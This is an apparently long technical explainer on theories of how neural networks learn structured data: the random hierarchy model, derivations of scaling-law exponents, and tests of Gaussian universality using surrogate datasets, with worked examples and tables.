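The model uses a set of rules to expand a class label into an input, level by level. Each of the $n_c$ labels can expand into any of $m$ strings of $s$ hidden symbols, and each hidden symbol can expand into any of $m$ strings of $s$ symbols one level down. After $L$ levels, the symbols form the visible input, of length $d = s^L$. Each level below the labels has $v$ different symbols. The rules are random but fixed for a given task, and each expansion picks one of its $m$ strings with equal probability. No two symbols on the same level can produce the same string, so each input has exactly one label.

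The smallest interesting case has two classes, two levels, three symbols per level and two strings of length two for each symbol.

| Symbol | Can turn into |
|---|---|
| Class + | XY or YZ |
| Class − | XZ or ZX |
| X | ab or ca |
| Y | bb or ac |
| Z | ba or cc |

Class + might turn into XY, then X into ca and Y into bb, which gives the input "cabb". The grammar produces 16 inputs, eight in each class. Replacing "ca" with "ab" in either half of an input never changes the label, so Cagnetta and colleagues call such strings synonyms. "ca" and "ab" differ in both positions, so comparing them letter by letter would not show that they are synonyms.

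Counting does show it. The next table gives the number of inputs in each class that begin with each string.

| First half | Class + | Class − |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 2 |
| ca | 2 | 2 |
| bb | 2 | 0 |
| ac | 2 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 2 |
| cc | 0 | 2 |

Strings with the same counts are synonyms. A learner can replace each string with a new symbol shared by its synonyms, which shortens the input from four symbols to two, and then repeat the procedure on the shorter input. In a grammar with more levels, the learner repeats this until only the label is left.

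### How many examples a network needs

The number of possible inputs is $n_c\,m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$, which grows exponentially with the length of the input. Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with more layers than the grammar has levels need only about

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

examples to bring their error below a tenth of the error of random guessing. The table shows both numbers for $n_c = m = v = 8$ and $s = 2$.

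| Levels | Input length | Possible inputs | Examples for a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | 33,000 |

Two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible inputs even to reduce their error to 70 per cent of the error from guessing. Cagnetta and colleagues measured this only for two levels, but if it also holds for four, no dataset could be large enough. Depth alone doesn't help either, because deep networks in the kernel regime also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the grammar.

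The formula for $P^*$ estimates the training-set size at which the counts become reliable. In a training set of $P$ examples, a given string appears in a given place and class about $P/(n_c m v)$ times, so the relative chance variation in its count is about $\sqrt{n_c m v/P}$. The true differences between classes have a relative size of about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$. The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$. With three levels and 4,096 examples, each string appears about eight times in a given place and class, and the chance variation and the true differences are both about 35 per cent.

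This is a counting argument, and there is no proof that a deep network trained by gradient descent follows it. Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation is for a two-layer network that receives only one group of $s$ symbols and is trained for a single gradient step. The step changes the weights for each string by an amount that depends only on how often the string occurs in each class, so with enough data, synonyms get the same weights. In trained deep networks, exchanging synonyms stopped affecting the inner layers at about $n_c m^L$ examples, the same point at which the error fell. The evidence that the formula applies to deep networks is therefore mostly experimental, and the experiments agree well with it.

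### Removing the correlations

If the top rules of the small grammar instead turn class + into XY or YX and class − into XX or YY, the symbol Z no longer occurs, and each of the strings ab, ca, bb and ac begins exactly two inputs in each class. Because these counts are identical, they no longer show which strings are synonyms. The label depends on whether the two hidden symbols are equal, which is the parity problem with each bit written as one of two strings.

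Cagnetta and colleagues used the same method to remove the correlations between strings and labels at every level of larger grammars. Convolutional networks with a matching architecture stayed close to random guessing, in most cases even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. The grammars were still hierarchical, with the same number of levels and synonyms. A theorem that assumes only that the data are hierarchical therefore leaves out the correlations that made learning possible.

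In *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025), Danhofer, Poggio and colleagues argue that deep networks succeed because the functions people want them to learn are compositionally sparse. Such a function may have many inputs, but it can be built from simple functions that each depend on only a few. They also argue that every efficiently computable function has this property, so practical learning problems very probably have it too.

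In the random hierarchy model with three levels and eight symbols, a table listing the label of every input would have 17 million entries. Because the labels are built hierarchically, seven small tables can replace it, each giving the hidden symbol for every pair of symbols, with 448 entries in total. A deep network can store these tables. A standard counting bound implies that about 9,300 examples would be enough for an error of 10 per cent if a learner could search through all possible tables.

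But gradient descent fails once the correlations are removed, even though the function is just as sparse, the network can represent it just as easily and the counting bound is the same. Shamir's cosine wave is a similar case, since it is only a sum followed by one simple function. If every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, sparsity cannot separate the tasks that networks learn from those they don't. It may well be necessary, and Danhofer, Poggio and colleagues list learnability and optimisation among the open questions. A theory of what training finds has to add a condition on the signal that gradient descent receives along the way, such as the correlations here or the staircase property for Boolean inputs.

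### Predicting the next symbol

Language models learn without labels by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, adapted the model to this task by hiding the last symbol of each input. The relevant correlations are now between the last symbol and the earlier ones. They weaken with distance because more distant symbols have their common ancestor higher up in the tree.

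Each correlation becomes detectable once it exceeds the sampling noise. For level $\ell$ this takes about

$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1 - m/v^{s-1}}$$

examples, and the network can then use the last $s^\ell - 1$ symbols before the hidden one. For $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, the formulas give the following steps.

| Level | Usable context | Examples needed | Possible last symbols, on average |
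|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 32 |
| 1 | 1 symbol | 340 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 3 symbols | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7 symbols | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, improved in steps at roughly these training set sizes. Each new level takes 64 times as much data as the last and divides the remaining avoidable uncertainty by about four. Many such steps together look like a power law with exponent $1/3$, because $64^{1/3} = 4$. In the classification task, however, networks learned all levels at about the same number of examples.

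### Tests on text and photographs

Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that in real text, too, the training-set size $P$ limits how much context a network can use. They tested this on lines from Shakespeare and on Wikipedia articles, split into single characters. In Shakespeare, the correlation between characters fell with distance $t$ roughly like $t^{-1.4}$. Sampling noise falls like $P^{-1/2}$, so the usable context should grow like $P^{1/2.8}$. A network that sees only $t$ characters should then stop improving at a training-set size proportional to $t^{2.8}$, which grows about sevenfold when the context doubles. After the loss curves for different context lengths were rescaled accordingly, they coincided, and the Wikipedia text gave a similar result.

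This is good evidence that weak correlations limit the usable context, but much weaker evidence for a tree structure, because the prediction depends only on how fast correlations decay. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that real text violates several of the model's assumptions, such as a fixed tree shape and unambiguous strings. For example, "I saw her duck" can be about a bird or about someone avoiding a ball.

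Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to ImageNet photographs, used a diffusion model to remove it and compared the results with the originals. A little noise changed only small details. At about half of the full noising time, the class of the image suddenly changed. Beyond that point, the new image often kept details of the original. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

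They then fed the old and new images to a trained classifier and compared its activations, using 10,000 images. At the transition, similarity dropped sharply in the last layer but declined smoothly in the early layers. After the transition, similarity was highest in the early layers. This conflicts with an earlier finding, from the work that introduced this test, that only large-scale features survive heavy noise in pictures of faces.

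The random hierarchy model reproduces the sudden change. Suppose the noisy observation of each visible symbol gives probability $p$ to the correct symbol. An ideal denoiser that knows the rules combines neighbouring symbols to infer the hidden symbol above them, then does the same one level up. For $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, only a quarter of all pairs are allowed, so the denoiser can often use a neighbour to correct a mistake. Iterating the approximate formula of Sclocchi and colleagues over ten levels gives a threshold at about $p = 0.29$. Starting from $p = 0.35$, the probability of the correct class label is 0.97, but starting from $p = 0.25$ it is 0.03, which is no better than guessing. The visible symbols have no such threshold, so some of them survive when the class does not.

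A sudden change of class alone is not evidence for a hierarchy, since it also occurs when each class is a single Gaussian cloud. According to Sclocchi and colleagues, such simpler models do not reproduce the other observations, but their comparison is qualitative. They used the classifier's layers as a stand-in for the levels of the hierarchy, and nobody has estimated $m$, $v$ or $s$ for photographs.

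Later work looked at which parts of the data change together. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) predicts that these changes have a characteristic length that grows near the transition, and notes that this growth is absent from earlier theories without a hierarchy. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) reports the transition in both images and language. A growing length is a more specific prediction than a sudden change of class, so it is a better test of whether real data have the assumed hierarchy.

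Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues also compared $P^*$ with the number of examples that networks need on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, the formula gives between 1,250 and 34,000 examples, which they consider comparable to what modern architectures need. But they chose the numbers of levels and synonyms because these seemed reasonable. With two to four levels instead of three, the range would be 250 to 506,000, so almost any measured number would fall within it.

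### Rules that are not equally common

The original model uses all rules equally often, but in real text a word's frequency is roughly a power of its rank (Zipf's law). *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) therefore gives the $k$-th rule of each symbol on one level a probability proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$.

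For classification, the error then falls as a power of the number of examples:

$$\varepsilon(P) \approx s^{L-1}\left(\frac{P}{v\,m^{L-1}}\right)^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

The hierarchy determines when the error starts to decline, and the rule frequencies determine the exponent of the decline. The same exponent appears in a model by Hutter that has no hierarchy and only memorises. In Hutter's model, each example contains one feature, and the learner is right if it has seen that feature before. After $P$ examples it has seen most features with probability above $1/P$, which are about the first $P^{1/(1+a)}$. The remaining features have a total probability of about $P^{-a/(1+a)}$. The exponent alone therefore does not show whether a network has learned the grammar or only memorised features.

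For next-token prediction, the uneven frequencies affected the details of the curve and the loss that remains with unlimited data, but not the exponent, which still depended only on the hierarchy.

### An exponent from measured statistics

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern known as a scaling law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from two measured properties of the text, without assuming a grammar. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance $n$ between them, which they describe by $n^{-\beta}$. The second is how fast $H_n$, the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach from the previous $n$ tokens, approaches its limit $H_\infty$ as $n$ grows. They assume that the gap $H_n - H_\infty$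 shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$.

As before, $P$ tokens of training text are enough to detect correlations up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to the value of $H_n$ there, so

$$\mathcal L(P) - H_\infty \;\propto\; P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on two datasets to test this.

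| Dataset | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by language models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 136 times |

The slopes of the measured loss curves were compatible with these predictions, but the uncertainty is large in practice, since the range for WikiText allows anything from about 65 to 390 times as much data. Stronger evidence comes from the separate loss curves for predictions from 1, 2, 3 and more previous tokens, which nearly coincided after rescaling with the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. This tests a whole family of curves instead of one slope. For a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, however, the curves coincided better with $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.7, outside the measured range, and nobody has explained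 why.

Predicting how the loss depends on the amount of text also requires first training a good model on a lot of that text. Counting tokens gives $\beta$, but counting contexts of many tokens is infeasible, so Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained networks. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text.

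Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues also treat $H_\infty$ as negligible when they fit $\gamma$. This matters little for the agreement within the measured range, because a nonzero limit would flatten the loss as a function of both context and data, but it would matter a lot for extrapolation. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and on WikiText the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. The researchers say it is an open question whether the theory holds for models with trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

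### Why a power law is weak evidence

Suppose an experimenter measures only an exponent of 0.185. Each of the following accounts can produce that value with a suitable choice of one number.

| Account | Exponent | Choice that gives 0.185 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression, squared target coefficients falling like $i^{-b}$ | $b - 1$ | $b = 1.185$ |
| Memorising features of unequal frequency | $a/(1+a)$ | $a = 0.23$ |
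| Classification in a hierarchy with unequal rules | $a/(1+a)$ | $a = 0.23$ |
| Next-symbol prediction in a hierarchy with $v = 32$, $s = 2$ | $\log(v/m)/(2\log m)$ | $m \approx 12.5$ |

These accounts use different measures of error, and for some of them the value may be unrealistic for a particular dataset. But a straight line on a logarithmic plot is not enough to tell which one is right. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) gives another account, deriving scaling laws from word frequencies through the rate at which a text's vocabulary grows with its length. Barkeshli and coauthors, whom Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues cite, found power-law learning curves for random walks on graphs, even though the data contain no explicit power law.

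An exponent becomes real evidence when researchers have fixed the adjustable number beforehand by a separate measurement, as in the work on TinyStories and WikiText. The successful prediction in that work still does not support a hierarchy in particular, because the formula would be the same for any text with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in which networks learn quickly within the usable context. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues still classed scaling laws as empirical laws, like those of Kepler and Hooke, and listed predicting them among ten open directions. The tests so far cover two datasets and fairly small models, and no theory yet reliably predicts the exponents for realistic training.

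### Checking for limited context and for a hierarchy

A reader can check the limit on context with a single collection of text by estimating $\beta$ from the correlation between tokens at different distances, then training networks with contexts of 8, 16 or 32 previous tokens on increasing amounts of the text. For $\beta = 0.88$, doubling the context should multiply the amount of text at which the loss levels off by about 3.4. If this amount hardly changes with the context length, correlations do not limit the network.

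Text without any hierarchy could pass that test, so checking for hierarchy requires another one. The reader can replace a phrase with one of the same kind, such as "the old man" with "my younger sister", and then with one of a different kind, such as "ran home quickly". The deeper layers' activations at the words that follow should change less after the first replacement than after the second. As the training set grows, this difference should appear for short phrases first and for whole clauses later. If it appears for all lengths at the same training set size, or never appears, the network is not learning the text level by level as the model predicts.

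## Replacing real data with simpler data that share its statistics

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues used two statistics measured from training text to predict how a language model's loss falls as the amount of that text grows. If only those statistics matter, artificial text that shares them should give the same loss curve. Researchers have tested many such claims by building artificial data and training models on them.

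The experimenter first chooses statistics, such as the mean and covariance of the images in each class, and then generates surrogate data that match them and are otherwise as random as possible. For a mean and covariance, the surrogate is a Gaussian sample. The experimenter then trains the same model on the real data and on the surrogate, and compares a quantity named in advance, such as the test error after 1,000 steps. If the two values agree, the other properties of the real data do not matter for that quantity. They may still matter for a different quantity, or for the same one later in training.

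Gaussian universality is the claim that a quantity stays the same when Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance replace the real data. The term covers several properties, and a model can have one without having another. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Performance universality means that the error stays the same after the replacement. Score universality means that the score $\theta\cdot x$ of a linear model on a new input has a Gaussian distribution. Minimizer universality means that the trained weights $\theta$ have an approximately Gaussian distribution across training sets.

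### Where a Gaussian surrogate works

Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, trained linear models on images with random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. Let $\alpha = n/p$ be the number of examples per input coordinate. For squared loss with almost no regularisation, the theory for Gaussian data gives the average training loss

$$\tfrac12\max\!\big(0,\ 1 - \tfrac1\alpha\big).$$

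The formula gives 0.25 when there are twice as many examples as coordinates. Before training, Gerace and colleagues passed images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 through a fixed preprocessing step, such as multiplication by a random matrix followed by a nonlinear function. The losses on all three datasets were indistinguishable from the formula's values.

The agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the formula holds for any inputs in which no coordinate is a linear combination of the others. A linear model with $p$ weights can fit $p$ of the $n$ dimensions of the label vector and leaves the rest unchanged. Random labels have no preferred direction, so on average the model removes a share $p/n$ of their variance. Since this is true for both photographs and Gaussian noise, the agreement is not evidence that photographs resemble Gaussian data.

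The regularised version is a better test. With a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, the smallest value of the squared loss plus the penalty averages

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu_i},$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of inner products between training inputs, divided by $n$. These do depend on the data. Gerace and colleagues found that the Gaussian prediction still matched once they used each dataset's own covariance, so the eigenvalues must be close to those of a Gaussian sample. The prediction also matched for the hinge loss, which has no such simple formula. Their proof covers mixtures of Gaussian clouds, with the extra condition for these cases that the clouds are homogeneous, or roughly alike in shape.

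Random labels contain nothing to learn, but in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) used labels that depend on the input through a random direction $\theta_0$, with added noise. On the same three image datasets, again after random preprocessing, the training losses followed the Gaussian predictions, as did the test errors of regression with more examples than coordinates.

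The result on test errors is more impressive, because matching the mean and covariance does not guarantee it. Suppose half the inputs come from a Gaussian cloud with variance 0.1 in every direction, and half from one with variance 1.9, both centred at zero. The overall variance is 1. With $\alpha = 2$, a linear target and label noise of variance $\Delta$, unregularised regression has a training error of $\Delta/2$ on both this mixture and its Gaussian surrogate. In high dimension, however, the test error beyond the unavoidable noise is about $\Delta$ on the surrogate and $2.3\Delta$ on the mixture. Photographs that differ widely in contrast are a bit like this mixture, so they could match their Gaussian surrogate perfectly in training error and still differ greatly from it in test error.

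### Why averaging makes scores Gaussian

A linear model uses an input only through its score, the sum of the terms $\theta_i x_i$. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small and weakly dependent terms is approximately Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each term. The mean and variance of the score depend only on the mean and covariance of the inputs. If the scores are Gaussian, replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance changes little. A proof also has to show that the trained weights hardly change. One common method replaces the training examples with Gaussian ones one at a time and bounds the sum of the small effects.

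This argument requires that no single non-Gaussian direction dominates the score. Suppose each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If 1,000 coordinates have equal weights, a histogram of the scores looks like a bell curve, but if one coordinate has 80 per cent of the squared weight and the others share the rest, the histogram has two humps. Training can break the requirement because it tends to align the weights with directions that help predict the label, and such a direction may be non-Gaussian.

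### Where the surrogate fails

Pesce and colleagues studied when a single Gaussian can replace data made of several Gaussian clouds. It gives the correct training and test errors if the clouds have the same covariance, the target direction is uncorrelated with their centres, and the loss and labels meet a symmetry condition. A random target direction in high dimension meets the condition on the centres almost automatically, but even a small correlation with the centres changes the errors.

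For example, take two clouds of variance 1 centred at $+3$ and $-3$ along some direction. A Gaussian surrogate with the same mean and covariance has variance 10 along that direction. If the label is the sign of this coordinate, only 2.3 per cent of the real points lie within distance 1 of the boundary, but 25 per cent of the surrogate points do. For a label that depends on a perpendicular direction instead, the two datasets look the same. In real classification tasks, the label is often closely related to the clusters. In MNIST, for instance, the digit largely determines an image's cluster.

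An obvious improvement is to use a separate Gaussian for each class. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, show that this can fail too. In their model, an input is a sum of independent factors,

$$x = \sum_{k=1}^p (y\,s_k + e_k)\,v_k,$$

where $y = \pm1$ is the label, the $v_k$ are fixed vectors and the $e_k$ are noise terms of variance 1. A few factors are informative, with $s_k > 0$, and the others have $s_k = 0$. The errors match those of the Gaussian surrogate if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class. The distribution of the uninformative factors does not matter, because the score averages over many of them.

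The Gaussian surrogate can make a problem look harder or easier than it is. Suppose the data have one informative factor with $s = 1.5$, whose noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In the positive class the factor is 0.5 or 2.5, so its sign always gives the right label, whereas in the surrogate the sign is wrong 6.7 per cent of the time. With $s = 0.5$, the sign is wrong half of the time on the real data but only 31 per cent of the time on the surrogate.

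Mai and Liao also found that squared loss is a partial exception. A classifier trained with squared loss on the surrogate has the same error on any given test set as one trained on the real data. The training data therefore affect the error only through their class means and covariances, but the error still depends on whether the test data are real or Gaussian.

Yaakoubi and colleagues tested universality on MNIST by training a linear classifier on the raw pixels, with the digits 3 and 6 as one class and 4 and 7 as the other. The distribution of the classifier's scores was clearly not Gaussian, and its test performance differed substantially from that of a classifier on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Their theory matched both the score distribution and the test performance. It approximates the score by $x\cdot\mu_* + \alpha_* z$, where $\mu_*$ is the average of the trained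 weights over training sets, $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha_*$ sets the size of the noise. Only the noise term has to be Gaussian, so all the non-Gaussian structure enters through $x\cdot\mu_*$. The theory relies on a conjectured extension of a theorem about Gaussian matrices, so much of the evidence for it currently comes from the close match on MNIST.

### Means first, then covariances

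These results concern linear models at the end of training. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, asked which statistics matter at each stage of training, starting with a single neuron. While its weights are small, the neuron is almost linear, and under squared loss its weights follow

$$\dot w \propto m - c\,\Sigma w,$$

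where $m$ is the difference between the two class means, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs and $c$ is a constant. At first the second term is negligible and $w$ grows along $m$. Later $w$ turns towards $\Sigma^{-1}m$, a classical classifier known as Fisher's linear discriminant, which also takes into account how much each class varies in each direction. If the means differ by (1, 1) and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25, the weights turn by 41 degrees between the two stages. As the weights grow further, the neuron's curvature matters, and fourth-order statistics of the inputs move the boundary again.

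A single neuron's decision boundary is always flat, so its function does not become more complicated during training. Training does change how much of the data distribution influences it. Refinetti and colleagues trained the neuron on two classes of points uniformly distributed in two rectangles, and on Gaussian surrogates of them. Test error was the same for all versions at first. It then became higher than with the original data, first for the surrogate with only the correct means and later for the one with the correct means and covariances.

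They then trained deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and on three surrogates, always from the same starting weights, and tested every network on real CIFAR-10 images. The next table shows how long a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, matched the test accuracy of one trained on the real images when it was trained on each surrogate instead.

| Training data | Shared with CIFAR-10 | Steps with equal accuracy |
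|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Mean and covariance of each class | about 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | Also some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5m, from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order structure | about 2,000 |

The other networks they tried, including a vision transformer, behaved similarly. So did a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, which makes it unlikely that the effect comes only from random starting weights.

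The natural next surrogate, matching all statistics of the real images up to third order and adding nothing beyond, cannot exist. This is because a distribution's cumulants, which measure what each order adds to the lower ones, are either all zero above the second order or nonzero at infinitely many orders. Refinetti and colleagues therefore used generative networks, and could not control exactly what the resulting surrogates share with the real images. The experiment supports the general order, with means and covariances learned first, but does not show that the network learns third-order statistics before fourth-order ones.

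The periods of agreement are also short. With a batch size of 128, 50 steps use about an eighth of the training set. Even 2,000 steps are less than 3 per cent of the full schedule of 200 epochs, or about 78,000 steps, although accuracy rises fastest in this early part.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real images and testing on surrogates. One test edits the real images of one class so that their mean and covariance match those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, a convolutional network assigned more than 40 per cent of the edited images to the new class, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This share fell later in training, and accuracy on purely artificial images often ended below chance. Early in training, some networks classified images made of independent random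 pixels more accurately than real ones.

They explain the order by expanding the average loss around the mean input $\mu$. For one coordinate, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \tfrac12 L''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \tfrac16 L'''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

The factorials make the later terms small at the start of training, unless the network's higher derivatives are large. Training can increase these derivatives, and higher-order statistics then begin to matter. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and the expansion doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks.

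### Surrogate text

For text, the counterparts of means and covariances are the frequencies of single tokens and of short sequences. Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies contain the same information as the moments of the text when each token is written as a one-hot vector. They generated one kind of text by drawing each token independently, and another by drawing each token based on the one before it. They then tested Pythia language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters at many points in their ordinary training.

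The loss on the independent tokens reached its early minimum before the loss on the pairs, as the theory predicts. Both minima occurred between about 60 and 260 steps, and both losses then rose until about step 1,000. In the larger models they later fell again. By then, a model predicted the tokens near the end of a long artificial text better than those near its beginning, so it was apparently inferring the text's statistics from the earlier tokens. A low loss on artificial text late in training therefore doesn't mean that the model relies mainly on pair frequencies to predict real text.

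Counting longer sequences quickly becomes impractical. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) instead limited how many tokens can interact. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, they trained simplified transformers whose attention weights do not depend on the input and whose only nonlinearity is squaring. With $k$ layers, such a network can represent interactions between at most $2^{k-1}+1$ tokens, which is 3 for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six. They used these networks to rewrite sentences from TinyStories, and the two-layer version produced text such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

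They trained a standard transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories and measured its loss on the rewritten ones. All the losses fell together at first. The loss on the three-token version hardly improved after 10,000 steps, and the loss on the nine-token version levelled off at about 30,000. The loss on the 33-token version was still falling when the measurements ended at 100,000 steps. The losses followed the same order in a small model trained to predict the next word and in an experiment on Wikipedia text.

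This method starts each rewritten text from a real sentence and changes one word at a time, so some longer-range structure may survive, as Rende and colleagues acknowledge. They found similar losses after 20 and 70 rounds of changes, which makes this less of a concern.

Measuring a network's outputs is not a substitute for surrogate data. *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* (2025) reports that the cumulants of a language model's output scores grow during training, and interprets this growth as the model learning higher-order correlations in the data. But the cumulants could also grow because the model's predictions become more confident, so their growth is weak evidence about which statistics of the text the model uses.

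### Right early and wrong at the end

A Gaussian assumption can therefore be accurate for a given network and dataset at the beginning of training but wrong by the end. The test error that Refinetti and colleagues measured for their single neuron matched a theory for Gaussian data at first, then diverged from it. Pesce and colleagues mention a similar result for two-layer networks, where universality holds for a few training steps but fails when the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

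The six points in the plane show why this is expected. The first step of logistic regression depends only on the class mean, but the limit of training depends on the points nearest the boundary, and a Gaussian sample with the same mean and covariance would have different nearest points. So agreement after 50 steps is no evidence for a theorem that assumes Gaussian data and describes the limit, though it may be good evidence for a theorem about the first few steps.

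The amount of data has a similar effect. When Refinetti and colleagues trained the neuron on a small sample and stopped at the best moment, it did equally well with real and Gaussian data. The difference appeared only with larger samples.

### MNIST and the kernel predictions

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues used the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz, which treats images as roughly Gaussian, to predict the test error of kernel regression on images. Yaakoubi and colleagues found that a Gaussian surrogate of MNIST gives the wrong error. Comparing the two studies' methods makes their results easier to reconcile.

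| | Kernel predictions | MNIST test |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Kernel regression with squared loss | Linear classifier |
| Data | CIFAR-5m, SVHN and small ImageNet images, some of them rescaled | Raw MNIST pixels |
| Quantity | Mean squared test error | Distribution of scores, and test performance |
| Taken from the real data | Covariance, and the coefficients of the true labels | Mean and covariance |

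The last row probably matters most. The kernel method does not replace the images and labels with a Gaussian sample, so it keeps information about how the true labels depend on real images, which the MNIST surrogate discards.

The loss matters too. Yaakoubi and colleagues derive that, with squared loss and a target that is linear in the inputs, the error depends only on the mean and covariance, even if the scores are far from Gaussian. In a simulation with two-humped inputs, a Gaussian surrogate predicted the error correctly for squared loss but failed once they mixed in some absolute loss. Kernel regression is close to this case because it uses squared loss and its target is linear in the kernel's features. However, the derivation does not directly cover kernel regression, because it assumes about as many coordinates as examples and inputs of nearly equal length. They do not name the loss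 when describing the MNIST test, but even squared loss would not guarantee agreement there, since a digit's class is not a linear function of its pixels.

The datasets also differ in the expected direction, since the kernel predictions too were worse on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which are more Gaussian. The two studies are therefore compatible, although nobody seems to have run both methods on the same images. Training with both squared and logistic loss on the same four digits and surrogate would show how much of the failure is due to the loss.

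### How a surrogate test can mislead

A metric can be too coarse to show a difference. Two classifiers that are each 80 per cent accurate can disagree on up to 40 per cent of the images. Refinetti and colleagues mainly compared test accuracy and recommend finer measures for future work. A simple one would be to compare the predictions for each image. Some quantities, such as the unregularised training loss with random labels, can't show any difference.

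Preprocessing can create the agreement between results on real data and results on simpler data. Multiplying the pixels by a random matrix makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of all the pixels, which is closer to Gaussian than a single pixel is. The results of Gerace et al. and Pesce et al. on such features are therefore informative about kernel-like methods, but less informative about a network trained on the original pixels.

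The surrogate can also differ from the real data in unintended ways. Gaussian images contain pixel values below zero or above the maximum, and a network may do badly on them for this reason alone. Belrose and colleagues therefore also tested surrogates with valid pixel values, and accuracy on these peaked later in training.

Estimating the covariance also introduces error. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and 3,072 coordinates per image. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from 5,000 images would range from about 0.05 to 3.2 depending on the direction. A Gaussian surrogate built from this estimate would contain the same errors. Belrose and colleagues corrected for this by shrinking the estimated covariance towards a simpler one.

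To check a Gaussian assumption on a new dataset, a reader can split the training set in half and fit one Gaussian per class to the first half, shrinking the covariance if there are few images per coordinate. The reader then trains the same network separately on the first half, the second half and samples from the Gaussians, with the same starting weights and number of examples, and measures the test error on real images throughout training. The difference between the two real halves shows how much results vary between samples of the same distribution. The Gaussian assumption is reasonable for the test error as long as the network trained on Gaussian samples stays within this variation. Once its error falls outside that range, a theorem that assumes Gaussian classes can't be relied on to predict the test error for the rest of training.
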